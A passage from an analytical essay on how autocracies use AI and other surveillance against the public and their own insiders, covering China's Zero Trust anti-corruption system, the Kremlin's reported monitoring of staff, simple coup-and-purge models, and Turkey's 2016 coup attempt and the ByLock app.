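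In an essay on China's surveillance state, Valentin Weber writes that Hangzhou could track cars a decade ago and now also tracks pedestrians, cyclists and goods. He writes that language models, especially those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras. Officers using older systems usually needed a face or a number plate to start a search, but a language model may let them type a description instead.

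Outside China, *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. It attributes much of the rise to AI, which only a few repressive states used heavily in 2021. The score can't confirm this, because it also covers censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, which governments can carry out without AI. The average also includes democracies. Still, the explanation is plausible, since falling costs have made AI tools affordable for poorer governments.

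Iran shows that such tools may do little against a very large protest. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the rules on head coverings. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, many women kept defying the rules, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and may have killed more than 30,000. This is consistent with the Chinese result. If police can identify everyone at a protest of two hundred people, they can visit them all at home afterwards, and people who expect a visit may stay away, but police can't visit a million people.

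### Ordinary officials

The best-documented attempt to use AI on a government's own staff is a Chinese anti-corruption system that its researchers called Zero Trust. The main account is a 2019 South China Morning Post article, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, for which Stephen Chen spoke to researchers and disciplinary officials, most of them anonymous.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, developed the Zero Trust system with the Communist Party's internal discipline agencies. The system could search more than 150 protected central and local government databases, which it used to map each official's family and friends. Disciplinary officers trained it by marking what looked unusual in old records. If an official's savings jumped, or a relative bought a car or bid for a government contract, the system estimated the chance that corruption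 was the cause and alerted the authorities if that chance passed a set level. It could also compare records from different sources to find invented figures, or use satellite images to check whether a village had built the road it had received money for.

The system was poor at explaining why it had flagged an official. Zhang Yi, a disciplinary official in Ningxiang, Hunan province, told the newspaper that his agency used the results only as a reference and checked them before acting. One computer scientist described a gentler use, in which a superior could contact an official early and warn him against misconduct.

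From 2012, the Zero Trust system helped catch 8,721 officials involved in embezzlement, abuse of power, misuse of funds and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The figure counts officials the authorities caught, not everyone the system flagged. One researcher said the system was right in most cases, but outsiders can't check that claim without a count of false alarms.

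Over the same period the party disciplined more than 1.4 million people, so Zero Trust played a part in only about 0.6 percent of cases. But it ran in just 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country's administrative areas. If cases were spread evenly, those places would have had about 14,000, and Zero Trust would have contributed to more than half of them. This estimate is very rough, because small rural counties have fewer officials than big cities, but it suggests that the system may have mattered a good deal where it ran.

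The most ambitious known system for watching Chinese officials ran in poor, isolated places far from the centres of power, such as the Mayang Miao autonomous county in Hunan. A researcher explained that its designers chose these places to avoid "large-scale resistance among bureaucrats", above all from the most powerful ones. They therefore kept the system away from the people who could threaten a ruler.

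They met resistance anyway. By the time the article appeared, Mayang, the city of Huaihua and Li county, all in Hunan, had switched the system off. Zhang said his agency was one of the few still using it and was under enormous pressure. A disciplinary official in Xiushui county, Jiangxi province, where the system was still running, said that nobody wanted to hand over the data, although officials usually gave in "with a bit of pressure". Some objected that no law or regulation allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. The researchers saw little or no hope of extending the system to the whole country.

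Corrupt officials may have shut down Zero Trust because it worked too well, but the account of their motives comes from people who built or used the system, and the local governments didn't answer the newspaper's questions. An honest official might also dislike a program that tracks his relatives' cars and can't show how it reached its conclusions. Whatever their motives, the local governments that had signed up to Zero Trust could also drop it, and the people it watched were their own staff.

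China's discipline agencies have continued to invest in AI. In January 2026 the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's top anti-corruption body, endorsed a digital system for inspection and supervision, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) in the state-run China Daily. The commission's communique also stressed that inspectors should use the technology lawfully and under regulation, possibly in response to objections like those in Xiushui. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) names DeepSeek among the campaign's leading tools.

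Much of the recent effort concerns public contracts. The state planning agency and seven other bodies have issued guidelines for AI systems that flag suspicious bids and monitor the committees that review bids, according to StratNews Global's *Xi Pushes AI to Root Out Bidding Corruption*. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes an early case. In January 2025 inspectors in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who administered state-owned assets, after AI flagged possible misconduct in several tenders. They found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes from bidders. The story comes from a documentary series by the state broadcaster, which was unlikely to include cases where the software flagged an innocent person.

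Bid-checking software also has a narrower task than Zero Trust had. It starts from a tender, which is already government business, whereas Zero Trust looked into an official's family, savings and property. Officials may find it harder to object to bid checks.

Other systems watch the lowest ranks of the state. China Daily (2025) reported that nearly 10 million people in Fujian province help to supervise village and neighbourhood officials through groups on the messaging app WeChat. The South China Morning Post article mentions a system in Guizhou province that tracked every police officer's movements and reported their status live. Of all these examples, Guizhou's comes closest to what a ruler would want during a coup, since he could see which armed men had left their posts. But the system covered police, not the soldiers who usually decide a coup.

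A ruler might search his officials' records for signs of disloyalty as well as corruption. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) draws on cases from democracies and dictatorships to argue that AI threatens civil servants' ability to resist abuses of power. Civil servants can delay, leak or refuse to carry out orders because politicians can't fully see what they think or do. But states now collect more data on their staff, and AI can merge records that were once kept in separate systems, so a leader can find and punish large numbers of people he considers disloyal.

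This would benefit a dictator, but in a different way from protection against a coup. A clerk who leaks a document can embarrass him, and a tax office that works slowly can deprive him of money, but neither can arrest him. Monitoring officials protects him from rivals mainly when it reaches people close to those rivals. For example, a general's quartermaster and former deputy both sign contracts, and a corruption case against either can damage the general.

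### Insiders who could stage a coup

Russia had such a case recently, though apparently without AI. In early March 2026 the authorities arrested Ruslan Tsalikov, a former deputy to Sergei Shoigu, on charges of embezzlement, money laundering and bribery. Shoigu is a former defence minister and now secretary of the Security Council. HNGN's *Kremlin Reportedly Beefing Up Security Amid Fear Of Coup Against Putin* (2026) describes a European intelligence agency's dossier on the arrest, which CNN obtained. The agency thought the arrest broke unwritten agreements by which members of the elite protect one another, and made an investigation of Shoigu himself more likely. It associated Shoigu with the risk of a coup because he still had influence in the high command.

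The same dossier contains the most direct recent claim that a major autocrat is watching the people around him. WTOP News' *El Kremlin refuerza la seguridad en torno a Putin* (2026), a Spanish version of CNN's report, describes surveillance systems the Kremlin installed in the homes of President Vladimir Putin's close staff. His cooks, bodyguards and photographers may not use public transport, and visitors go through two security checks. People who work near him may carry only phones without internet access. According to the dossier, Putin had worried since the beginning of March about leaks and a coup, and particularly that members of the elite might try to kill him with a drone.

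These articles call for caution because they all rest on one dossier, from an agency whose government presumably supports Ukraine in its war with Russia. Western agencies rarely leak such detailed accounts, and Mint's *Surveillance systems, body screenings* reports a suggestion that European officials released this one because they hoped for Russia's internal collapse. A story about a frightened ruler and a disloyal former minister would serve that hope whether or not it was true. It might even help create the distrust it describes if Putin or his generals read it.

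Even if the press accounts are correct in every detail, the surveillance they describe covers cooks, bodyguards and photographers. These insiders are close enough to the ruler to poison or shoot him, but they couldn't take over the government. The accounts don't mention surveillance in the homes of generals or ministers. They don't mention AI either, so a camera in a bodyguard's hallway may feed a program that learns his habits, or an officer may simply watch the footage.

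The rule about phones may even reduce the data available for AI to analyze. A phone with no internet access is harder for Ukrainian or American spies to use as a microphone, but it also produces no app messages or web searches for Putin's own services to read. The phone company can still record calls and rough locations, but a ruler who fears foreign intelligence may want his staff to produce as little data as possible.

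*Angst um Wladimir Putin*, an article on the German website *News.de*, describes a more extreme version of the same problem. Russian security agencies reportedly took offline a surveillance network that protects Putin, temporarily, after the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, because they feared a similar operation. The article is a weak source for a claim about secret Russian security measures, but the fear makes sense, since a system that constantly tracks the ruler's inner circle would also help someone who wanted to kill him.

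Press reports linking spyware to the phones of royals and senior officials in several countries, including Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, are another possible source of evidence. The proof behind these reports varies in strength, and people often assume that a phone was hacked because its owner's name appeared on a list.

| What investigators have | What it can show | What it leaves open |
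|---|---|---|
| A phone number on a leaked list | Someone recorded the number, perhaps as a possible target | Whether anyone attacked the phone |
| Traces of spyware on the phone itself | An attempted or successful attack | Often, who ordered it and what they copied |
| Records of what happened to the copied data | Whether people or software analysed it | Whether the analysis was accurate |

To show that a regime used AI on an insider, an investigator needs the evidence in the last row. An officer can read the messages from one minister's phone without AI. But if three hundred ministers, generals and relatives each send a hundred messages a day, he would have 30,000 to read daily, and a language model would clearly help. A confirmed phone infection therefore proves that someone was interested in an insider and makes AI analysis possible, but the analysis would take place on a computer that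 outside investigators almost never get to examine.

A ruler also may not need a separate system to watch his elite. A camera network that tracks every car in the capital tracks the defence minister's too, and phone companies keep the same kind of records for a colonel as for a student. To use this data against insiders, the security service mainly needs permission to search for certain names, and perhaps the removal of a rule that hides senior people from ordinary police. Such a change might never appear in a contract, so some systems that count as surveillance of the public may already be used to watch insiders as well.

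### Why is there so little evidence about insiders?

Secrecy is the most obvious explanation for why there is less evidence of regimes using AI on their elites than on the public. Millions of people pass police cameras, and some of them complain, sue or photograph the equipment, while a general who finds a microphone in his car is unlikely to go to court. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone, and he took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights and won.

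Researchers' methods make the imbalance worse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from six countries, including a policing platform in China and Sfera in Russia. It includes only systems with enough public documentation in English to study. That criterion was sensible, but it would exclude almost any system a dictator had built to watch his ministers.

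A lack of reports that a regime uses AI on its elites is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Suppose there is an even chance that a regime uses AI on its generals, and a 20 percent chance that such use would come to light. If nothing comes to light, the chance that the regime is doing it falls only to 44 percent (0.4 divided by 0.9). For cameras in public squares, which might come to light 95 percent of the time, a lack of reports would lower an even chance to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones, a lack of reports is much stronger evidence against monitoring of the public than against monitoring of elites. It is also no reason to conclude that secret monitoring must be happening.

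Elites might also block monitoring. Zero Trust is the best evidence for this, since its designers avoided powerful officials from the start and weaker ones still got rid of it. Whether top elites can do the same depends on how much power the ruler has over them. In what Svolik calls a contested autocracy, allies may be strong enough to stop the dictator from searching their bank accounts, while an established autocrat can ignore their objections. If so, rulers will have the most trouble monitoring elites who are still strong enough to remove them.

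But officials can only block what they know about. County governments knew about Zero Trust because it needed their databases. A ruler can have the phone company copy his generals' call records without the generals' cooperation. He still needs someone to run the operation, and that person may also be a threat, as Kazakhstan's president apparently concluded when his security chief was arrested for treason in 2022. Elite resistance is therefore a better explanation for why open, official systems don't cover people at the top than for any lack of covert systems that do.

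The remaining explanation is that rulers don't need AI to watch insiders because older methods are good enough. AI is most useful when there are too many people to watch by hand. If following one person around the clock takes 20 officers, a security service needs 1,000 officers to follow 50 top insiders, but 600 million to follow the 30 million people in the Heilongjiang contract. Fifty insiders also form only 1,225 pairs, few enough for analysts to check.

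China has removed very senior officials with no sign that it needed software to do so. Zhou Yongkang, a former member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, had run the country's security system. He fell during the first five years of President Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, according to The Star's *China’s war on corruption* (2026). Zero Trust, which ran in remote counties, is very unlikely to have exposed him. By 2022 the campaign had punished at least 4.7 million officials, Walsh (2024) reported, citing the state-run Global Times. Publicly disclosed investigations of senior officials rose by 40 percent in 2023. Xi's inspectors may well have used computers in many of these cases, but they also had informants, interrogation and the power to detain almost anyone.

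The Kremlin's reported measures also fit this explanation. They are cameras at home, body searches, simpler phones and travel restrictions, nearly all of which a security chief in the 1970s would have understood. After a general was killed in December 2025, the Kremlin also extended a higher level of personal protection to ten more senior commanders. Bodyguards protect a general, but they also see whom he meets, and he can't easily dismiss them.

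Older methods work less well on the next level down, the few thousand colonels, deputy ministers and regional commanders. There are too many of them to follow in person or monitor with bodyguards and bugs, but few enough for investigators to follow up an alert. If dictators do use AI on insiders, it would add most to their existing methods at this level. A leak would also be hardest to recognise here, because a system that screened colonels for disloyalty might look to outsiders like another system for catching bribes.

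## Does watching insiders deter them or push them to strike first?

A colonel who learns that the security service can read his messages has a reason to give up plotting, because a plot is now more likely to fail. He also has a reason to strike first, because the messages may give the ruler grounds to arrest him even if he stays loyal. A coup is pre-emptive when the plotters launch it because they expect a purge if they wait.

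The simpler argument is for deterrence, since insiders should attempt fewer coups when they are less likely to succeed. In the earlier example of plotters who must recruit colleagues, heavier monitoring cut their best chance of success from 48 to 26 percent. Monitoring might also remove some of the suspicion that leads insiders to plot, depending on who gets the information.

### Who needs to see what

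Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties and legislatures, like ruling councils, can reassure a dictator's allies by letting them see what he is doing. An earlier version of the article, Boix and Svolik (2009), models how secrecy leads allies to rebel.

In the model, the ruler promises each ally a share of the benefits of rule, such as revenue or appointments. In a crisis there is nothing to share, so even an honest ruler gives them nothing. An ally who receives nothing can't tell whether the treasury is empty or the ruler has kept the money. Allies who suspect cheating can join a challenger's rebellion.

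Let *b* be what an ally receives from the ruler, *r* the punishment for joining a rebellion that fails, and *m* the proportion of allies who must join for it to succeed. Each ally has different information about what the challenger would pay. If the differences are small, the model implies that the allies rebel when the challenger's offer is worth more than *m*(*b* + *r*). Suppose that half the allies must join, and that the ruler's payment and the punishment are each worth 1. While the ruler pays, a challenger must offer more than 1 to overthrow him. If the payments stop, *b* falls to zero and any offer above 0.5 is enough. This is true whether the ruler is cheating his allies or a crisis has left him unable to pay.

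In a crisis, a council that inspects the accounts can save an honest ruler by showing his allies that the crisis is real. This requires that the allies can see what he does with money and appointments, and that they are still strong enough to threaten him. In Boix and Svolik's model, rulers abandon such institutions once power shifts markedly in their favour. Boix and Svolik also compared dictators' time in office and found that those who ruled with institutions lasted longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns.

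One-way surveillance can't do this, because the allies learn nothing from it about the treasury. In the model, it mainly raises *r*, since the ruler can find and punish more of the people who joined a failed rebellion. If *r* doubles to 2, the challenger must offer unpaid allies more than 1 instead of more than 0.5. But this also weakens the threat of rebellion that kept the ruler from cheating, so his allies have less reason to believe his promises.

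AI could also help a politburo check the ruler, for example by tracking state spending and appointments and sending every member the same report. But a ruler who wants to dominate his allies has little reason to buy such a system.

Autocrats who publish more economic data are also less likely to fall to coups. This may be because their insiders trust them more. Another possible explanation is that open data makes it easier for the public to mobilise, and insiders who fear an uprising are less willing to challenge the leader. Secret files on generals wouldn't help the public mobilise, so they wouldn't protect the leader in this way either.

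One-way surveillance could still calm a regime by reassuring the ruler. If he can't tell who is loyal, he may dismiss everyone who trained with a rival or comes from the wrong region. If he can see that most of them are harmless, he can leave them alone. But his insiders would have to trust him to do so, and better surveillance makes it easier for him to break that trust by showing him which officers are able and popular. He may want to remove those officers even if they are loyal.

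### When should an insider strike?

A simple model combines the two arguments. Suppose an insider values a successful coup at 10, staying in office at 4, and a failed coup or a purge at 0. Let *p* be the chance that a coup would succeed, and *q* the chance that the ruler purges him if he waits. On average, striking is worth 10*p* and waiting is worth 4(1 − *q*), so he strikes if 10*p* > 4(1 − *q*). The numbers below are made up.

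| Situation | Chance of success (*p*) | Chance of purge (*q*) | Value of striking | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 0.35 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 3.8 | Wait |
| Heavy monitoring, frequent purges | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.8 | Strike |
| Heavy monitoring, rare purges | 0.30 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 3.92 | Wait |

Heavy monitoring lowers a coup's chance of success from 35 to 30 percent. If the ruler also purges more often, and the risk of a purge passes 25 percent, the insider strikes even though his coup is less likely to work than it was under light monitoring. If the ruler purges less often than before, the insider has more reason to wait than he did under light monitoring. With these values, a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the risk of a purge offsets a fall of one point in the chance of success.

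A loyal insider's risk of being purged depends on how often the system wrongly flags him and how often the ruler purges the people it flags. If the false-positive rate is 1 percent a year and the ruler purges everyone flagged, the insider's risk is about 10 percent over a decade, and he waits. If the rate is 5 percent a year, his risk rises to about 40 percent, and he strikes first. The ruler could bring the risk back to about 10 percent by cutting the false-positive rate to 1 percent or by purging only one in five of the people flagged.

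Accurate information doesn't make up for a lack of restraint, at least if the ruler uses it to remove people who are merely capable. Restraint helps only if people know about it, because *q* is the insider's own estimate. A ruler who has privately decided to be lenient gains nothing if a general's unexplained arrest convinces all the general's friends that they are next.

The most dangerous insider is one who knows the security service has identified him. If he thinks he has a 90 percent chance of being purged, waiting is worth only 0.4 to him, so he should join any coup with more than a 4 percent chance of success.

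The ruler can also change the payoffs. If he sends suspects to a comfortable embassy instead of purging them, and the post is worth 2 to them, the insider in the second row gets 3.4 on average by waiting and no longer strikes. Raising the value of office from 4 to 5 has a similar effect. The model may exaggerate the temptation to strike, since it treats a purge and a failed coup as equally bad. In many regimes a failed plotter is imprisoned or shot, which is worse than the retirement a dismissed officer faces.

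However, the model covers only one man on his own. A purge that threatens two hundred officers at once gives them all the same reason to act, and each can guess that the others are thinking about it. The threat can therefore make a coup more likely to succeed, as well as making waiting more dangerous.

### When rulers purge

If purges can provoke coups, a careful ruler should purge when his insiders are too weak to respond. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, models this as a game with two periods. A coup would succeed with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> in the first period and, without a purge, *p*<sub>2</sub> in the second. A purge of size *c* reduces *p*<sub>2</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>/(1 + *c*) but leaves *p*<sub>1</sub> unchanged, because officers the ruler has just dismissed still have supporters in their old units. The insiders can see the purge happening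 and must decide whether to strike at once or accept it.

Insiders put up with a purge as long as their chance of a successful coup afterwards will be at least as good as it is now. If purging doesn't hurt the ruler too much, he therefore purges until the two chances are equal, which means setting *c* to *p*<sub>2</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1. For example, if a coup would have a 20 percent chance of success this year and a 40 percent chance next year, *c* is 1, and the purge cuts next year's chance to 20 percent. If the insiders' chance is better this year than next year, they strike whether he purges or not.

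A ruler thus has an opportunity to purge his insiders when they are temporarily weak. A new surveillance system might weaken them in this way if they don't yet know how to evade it but expect to learn. The ruler would then have a reason to purge quickly, while the insiders would have a reason to wait. But insiders who expect no recovery lose by accepting a purge of any size, so in the model they strike, even with poor odds.

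Sudduth gives several examples of rulers who misjudged their officers. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept most of the army's support and overthrew him in 1971. In Guinea-Bissau, President João Bernardo Vieira dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, in 1998, and Mané promptly rebelled. Pakistan's Nawaz Sharif, an elected prime minister, dismissed General Pervez Musharraf in 1999 while the general was out of the country. Officers refused to obey the new army chief, and within 17 hours they had arrested the new chief and Sharif.

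Striking first can also fail. A few months after Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three officers who had belonged to the group behind his coup. One of them, Major el Atta, organised a coup against Nimeiry. Other officers declined to join, loyal forces fought back, and the regime executed el Atta and the other leaders.

To test the theory, Sudduth collected news reports on all 438 leaders of 111 autocracies between 1969 and 2003. A purge meant dismissing or demoting soldiers or security ministers for political reasons, and leaders did this in 320 of about 3,200 years of rule, or one in ten. Under the theory, leaders who took power by coup should face little danger at first, because everyone has just seen how much support they have. In their first year, their odds of losing power to another coup were about a third of other leaders' odds, and their odds of carrying out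 a purge were about three times as high. Both differences faded with time.

Sudduth also compared each leader's estimated coup risk with the usual level in his country. For every percentage point the risk fell below that level, the odds of a purge rose roughly 8 to 11 percent. Rulers seem to purge when they feel safe, which fits China's recent military purges under an entrenched leader.

If rulers avoid the purges most likely to backfire, it is hard to tell from past cases whether purges cause coups. In Sudduth's data, leaders who purged had somewhat higher odds of losing power to a coup, but the estimate isn't statistically significant and is compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the odds to nearly a tripling. Even a firm finding of no effect wouldn't prove that purges are safe, because rulers would not have attempted the riskiest ones. A ruler who trusted a new monitoring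 system too much might attempt one of those.

Other data suggest more clearly that purges put rulers at risk. Across 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004, which had 134 coups, coups were more likely where rulers purged and less likely where there was an elected legislature. Autocracies with an elected legislature also purged less, averaging 0.18 purges a year compared with 0.34 in those with no legislature. An elected legislature gives insiders a place to state their demands and lets the ruler learn who is unhappy before they plot.

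The purge figures here come from *New York Times* reports of rulers jailing or executing opponents, including opponents outside the regime. Sudduth instead counts demotions and dismissals of people with access to force. Jailings and executions may be more strongly associated with coups because an officer who expects prison has less to lose than one who expects a demotion. But causation could also run the other way, if rulers arrest people because they sense a coup coming.

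Rulers also consider the risk of retaliation when they choose whom to purge. In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies set up between 1948 and 2000 by dictators whose coups had replaced a whole regime. These dictators were more likely to purge civilians than soldiers and security officials, who had armed forces behind them. But they purged soldiers and security officials who had been key plotters in the original coup significantly more often than other armed colleagues. In Iraq, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr removed General Hardan al-Tikriti and then General Salih Ammash, both of whom had led the 1968 coup with him. If AI made retaliation less likely to succeed, the armed insiders who have so far been too dangerous to purge would have the most to fear.

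Purges are only part of how rulers manage the people around them. Baturo and Olar (2026) argue that autocrats survive by managing elites in more mundane ways than accounts centred on conflict imply. A ruler might use a loyalty score mostly to decide whom to move to another ministry, which would barely raise an insider's *q* if he expected another good job.

### What follows a failed coup

An insider who strikes too early and fails may leave the ruler stronger than before. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, covers dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. It measures personal rule on a scale from 0 to 1, using eight indicators such as whether the dictator personally controls the security forces, promotes officers for loyalty and chooses the ruling party's executive. A dictator's score rose by an average of 0.009 in an ordinary year and 0.06 in a year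 when he survived a coup attempt.

Timoneda and colleagues also compared the three years before a failed coup with the three years after it. Scores were about 0.07 to 0.14 higher afterwards, depending on the method and the list of coups used. Over longer periods, the difference shrank to roughly 0.05 after controlling for other factors and was at best weakly significant. Scores didn't rise similarly after failed assassinations or the start of civil wars, so the change doesn't seem to be a general reaction to danger.

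They argue that a failed coup reveals who is loyal. Insiders have to take sides in public, and the ruler can then remove those who sided against him. The rest have seen that a rival faction might have taken over and thrown them out, so they are more willing to accept measures that protect him. In Libya, Muammar Qaddafi at first ruled with a council of twelve officers. After some of them helped organise a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five members, abolished it two years later, and brought men from his own tribe into sensitive army and security posts.

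Uncovering a plot through monitoring could have much the same effect, since it would also give the ruler names and an excuse. Uninvolved insiders may fear the discovery too, because they can expect to lose influence along with the guilty.

### From coups to assassination

Insiders change their methods as a leader gains personal power. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics* summarises research by John Chin, Abel Escribà-Folch, Wonjun Song and Joseph Wright, who analysed about 45,000 observations of autocracies between 1946 and 2010. Where the leader has little personal control, insiders tend to use coups that replace him but keep the regime. At middle levels of control, they turn to coups that replace the whole regime, because replacing only the leader has become harder. At the highest levels, even a well-coordinated coup is too risky, so they rely increasingly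 on assassination.

Surveillance could push insiders the same way, because a plot is harder to keep secret when it needs more recruits. If each approach to a potential recruit carries a 15 percent risk of exposure, a plot that needs one approach stays secret 85 percent of the time, while one that needs ten stays secret about 20 percent of the time. A bodyguard who acts alone doesn't have to approach anyone. He sends no messages about his plan and holds no unusual meetings, so a system that looks for suspicious connections has none to detect.

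Still, assassination is a poor substitute for a coup, because the killer seldom takes office and the regime may survive to punish him. In Svolik's count, coups removed about ten times as many dictators as assassins did, so the risk of assassination could double and still be much smaller than the risk of a coup in an ordinary dictatorship. The research also measures personal power, not surveillance, and a ruler can have much of one without the other. But even a limited shift from coups to assassination matters to the ruler, because deposed dictators sometimes live on in exile.

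### Turkey, July 2016

The coup attempt in Turkey on 15 July 2016 is the best-known recent case of officers who may have struck because surveillance had identified them. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had won contested elections, so he wasn't a dictator in the strict sense, and there is no public evidence that AI played any part. But the officers faced the choice that the model describes.

The government blames the attempt on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric who lived in the United States until his death in 2024 and denied any involvement. His sympathisers had risen in the police, the courts and the army while he and Erdoğan were allies, and the two men fell out openly in 2013. Many members of the movement used ByLock, a messaging app that anyone could download from public app stores for a time. In the year or so before the coup attempt, Turkey's intelligence agency obtained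 data from the app's server. Turkish officials later said the agency had used it to identify nearly 40,000 suspected members, about 600 of them ranking military personnel.

The same officials said the plotters had not used ByLock to plan the coup. Members had already stopped using the app because they realised the agency had broken into it. The agency therefore had a list of suspected sympathisers but no record of the plot, and some people on the list had good reason to think they were on it.

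They could also guess when the government would act. Turkey's Supreme Military Council met every August to decide which senior officers to promote or retire, and many expected it to remove suspected Gülenists that summer. Prosecutors were reportedly preparing arrests as well. An officer who expected to lose his career in August, and perhaps his freedom, had little to gain by waiting.

In the end, the warning came from an informer, an army officer who went to the intelligence agency on the afternoon of 15 July and described an operation planned for that night. The high command grounded military aircraft. The plotters had meant to start at about three in the morning, when the streets would be empty, but they moved that evening. Erdoğan's video call reached the public while people were still awake, crowds came out to confront the soldiers, and most of the army stayed out of it. By morning the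 coup had failed, and about 250 people had died, not counting the plotters.

The government suspended more than 2,700 judges within a day, so fast that critics concluded it already had lists of names. Within two weeks it had discharged 149 generals and admirals, over 40 percent of the total. Over the next two years, emergency decrees removed more than 100,000 public employees, including many teachers. In 2017 a referendum gave the presidency much greater powers, which fits the pattern Timoneda and colleagues found.

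Accounts differ on how far fear of a purge caused the attempt. That fear may explain the timing better than the motive, since officers who wanted power anyway would also have preferred to act before August. Some participants may not have been Gülenists. Opposition politicians claimed that the government knew of the plot and let it go ahead, which the government denies. The plotters' statements are hard to rely on because many spoke in custody, and some later said that interrogators had tortured them.

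ByLock's reliability as evidence is also disputed. Turkish courts treated use of the app as enough to convict someone of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. In December 2017, prosecutors acknowledged that they had wrongly linked 11,480 people to it, because other apps had redirected their phones to ByLock's server without their knowledge. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher whose conviction rested mainly on ByLock. It found that Turkish judges had in effect presumed guilt from use of the app and had not given him a proper chance to challenge the data. About 8,500 similar applications were pending before the court.

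The Turkish government says that ByLock was made for Gülen's followers and that the data are sound. Even if most of the list was accurate, an officer listed by mistake had as much reason to expect a purge as a real plotter, and staying loyal would not have protected him.

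## How often have security chiefs turned on the rulers they served?

On the day of the Turkish coup attempt, the head of the intelligence agency, Hakan Fidan, took the informer's warning to the army command. Erdoğan later said he first heard of the plot that evening from his brother-in-law and couldn't reach Fidan when he tried. Fidan kept his post and later became foreign minister, so Erdoğan evidently didn't regard the delay as a betrayal. But for several hours, Erdoğan's safety had depended on what Fidan passed on and to whom.

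Any ruler who has his insiders watched risks being overthrown by the watchers, because they are insiders too. In *The Weakness of the Strongmen*, Kotkin (2026) argues that the professionals who carry out repression keep a regime in power but also pose the greatest threat to it.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In the classic version, a ruler who faces a dangerous enemy, such as a foreign army or a rebellion, must strengthen his guards, which makes a coup more likely. If he keeps them weak, he may lose to the enemy.

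In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) object that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, the ruler gives a general resources, and the general decides whether to attempt a coup. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth *b*, and he loses *c* if he attempts a coup, whether or not it succeeds. Whoever rules afterward must fight an outside threat of size *T*, and loses everything if the threat wins.

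Let *S* be the general's strength (his resources multiplied by his competence), and let the ruler's own defences have strength 1. The general beats the ruler with probability *S*/(*S* + 1) and an outside threat of strength *T* with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). He stays loyal if *T* is at least (*S*/*c*)[*S*/(*S* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]. If *S* is 4, a coup would succeed 80 percent of the time. If *b* is also 0.4 and *c* is 0.2, the general stays loyal when the threat is at least as strong as he is.

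| Size of threat (*T*) | Chance that the general beats it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.27 | 0.33 | Coup |
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Loyalty, just |
| 8 | 33% | 0.13 | 0.07 | Loyalty |

The general bears the full losses from a coup in every row, but as the threat grows he is less likely to survive and enjoy the prize. In this model, a ruler who knows how large the threat is can therefore always prevent a coup, although he may have to keep the army too weak to meet the threat fully. The ruler also appoints the most capable general he can find. In an earlier model by Egorov and Sonin, rulers prefer less capable subordinates because capable ones are better at noticing when betrayal would benefit them. McMahon and Slantchev reply that competence is free to the ruler but resources are not, so the ruler does better with a capable general and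 a smaller budget.

In the model, coups occur again when only the general knows the size of the threat. A ruler who expects a large threat builds up his forces, and if the threat turns out to be small, the general uses them against him. This matters especially for security chiefs, whose job is to know more about threats than the ruler does. According to the article's *Appendix C*, armed forces have an incentive to misreport threats if honest reports would lead to tighter restrictions on them. Regimes often create extra intelligence services to get a second opinion. A ruler may also be in more danger after his general has defeated the enemy, since fear of that enemy may have kept the general loyal.

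Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, departs from McMahon and Slantchev's assumption that the general loses everything if outsiders overthrow the ruler. Paine argues that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they can also betray a ruler by not defending him against an uprising or rebellion. Rulers fear competent armies mainly for this reason. They can rely on such an army only against radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime's elite.

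Suppose the general in the table could expect a position worth 0.3 if he stood aside and let the outsiders win. Standing aside would then be better for him than loyalty in all three rows, and better than a coup in the last two. The models' predictions about large threats therefore differ because they are based on different assumptions about what the guards would lose.

A secret police chief usually has less to gain from a revolution than a general does. Crowds often welcome soldiers who change sides, but in January 1990 East German protesters stormed the headquarters of the Stasi, the secret police. By Paine's reasoning, a security chief should defend the ruler against an uprising more reliably than the army would. He has no such reason to resist a coup that would leave the regime and his agency in place.

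Some regimes may largely avoid the dilemma. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion are typically durable because their leaders share power with military commanders. The leaders had to give those commanders real control to win the war, and the two groups' long history together makes later promises believable.

### Seoul, Tunis and Khartoum

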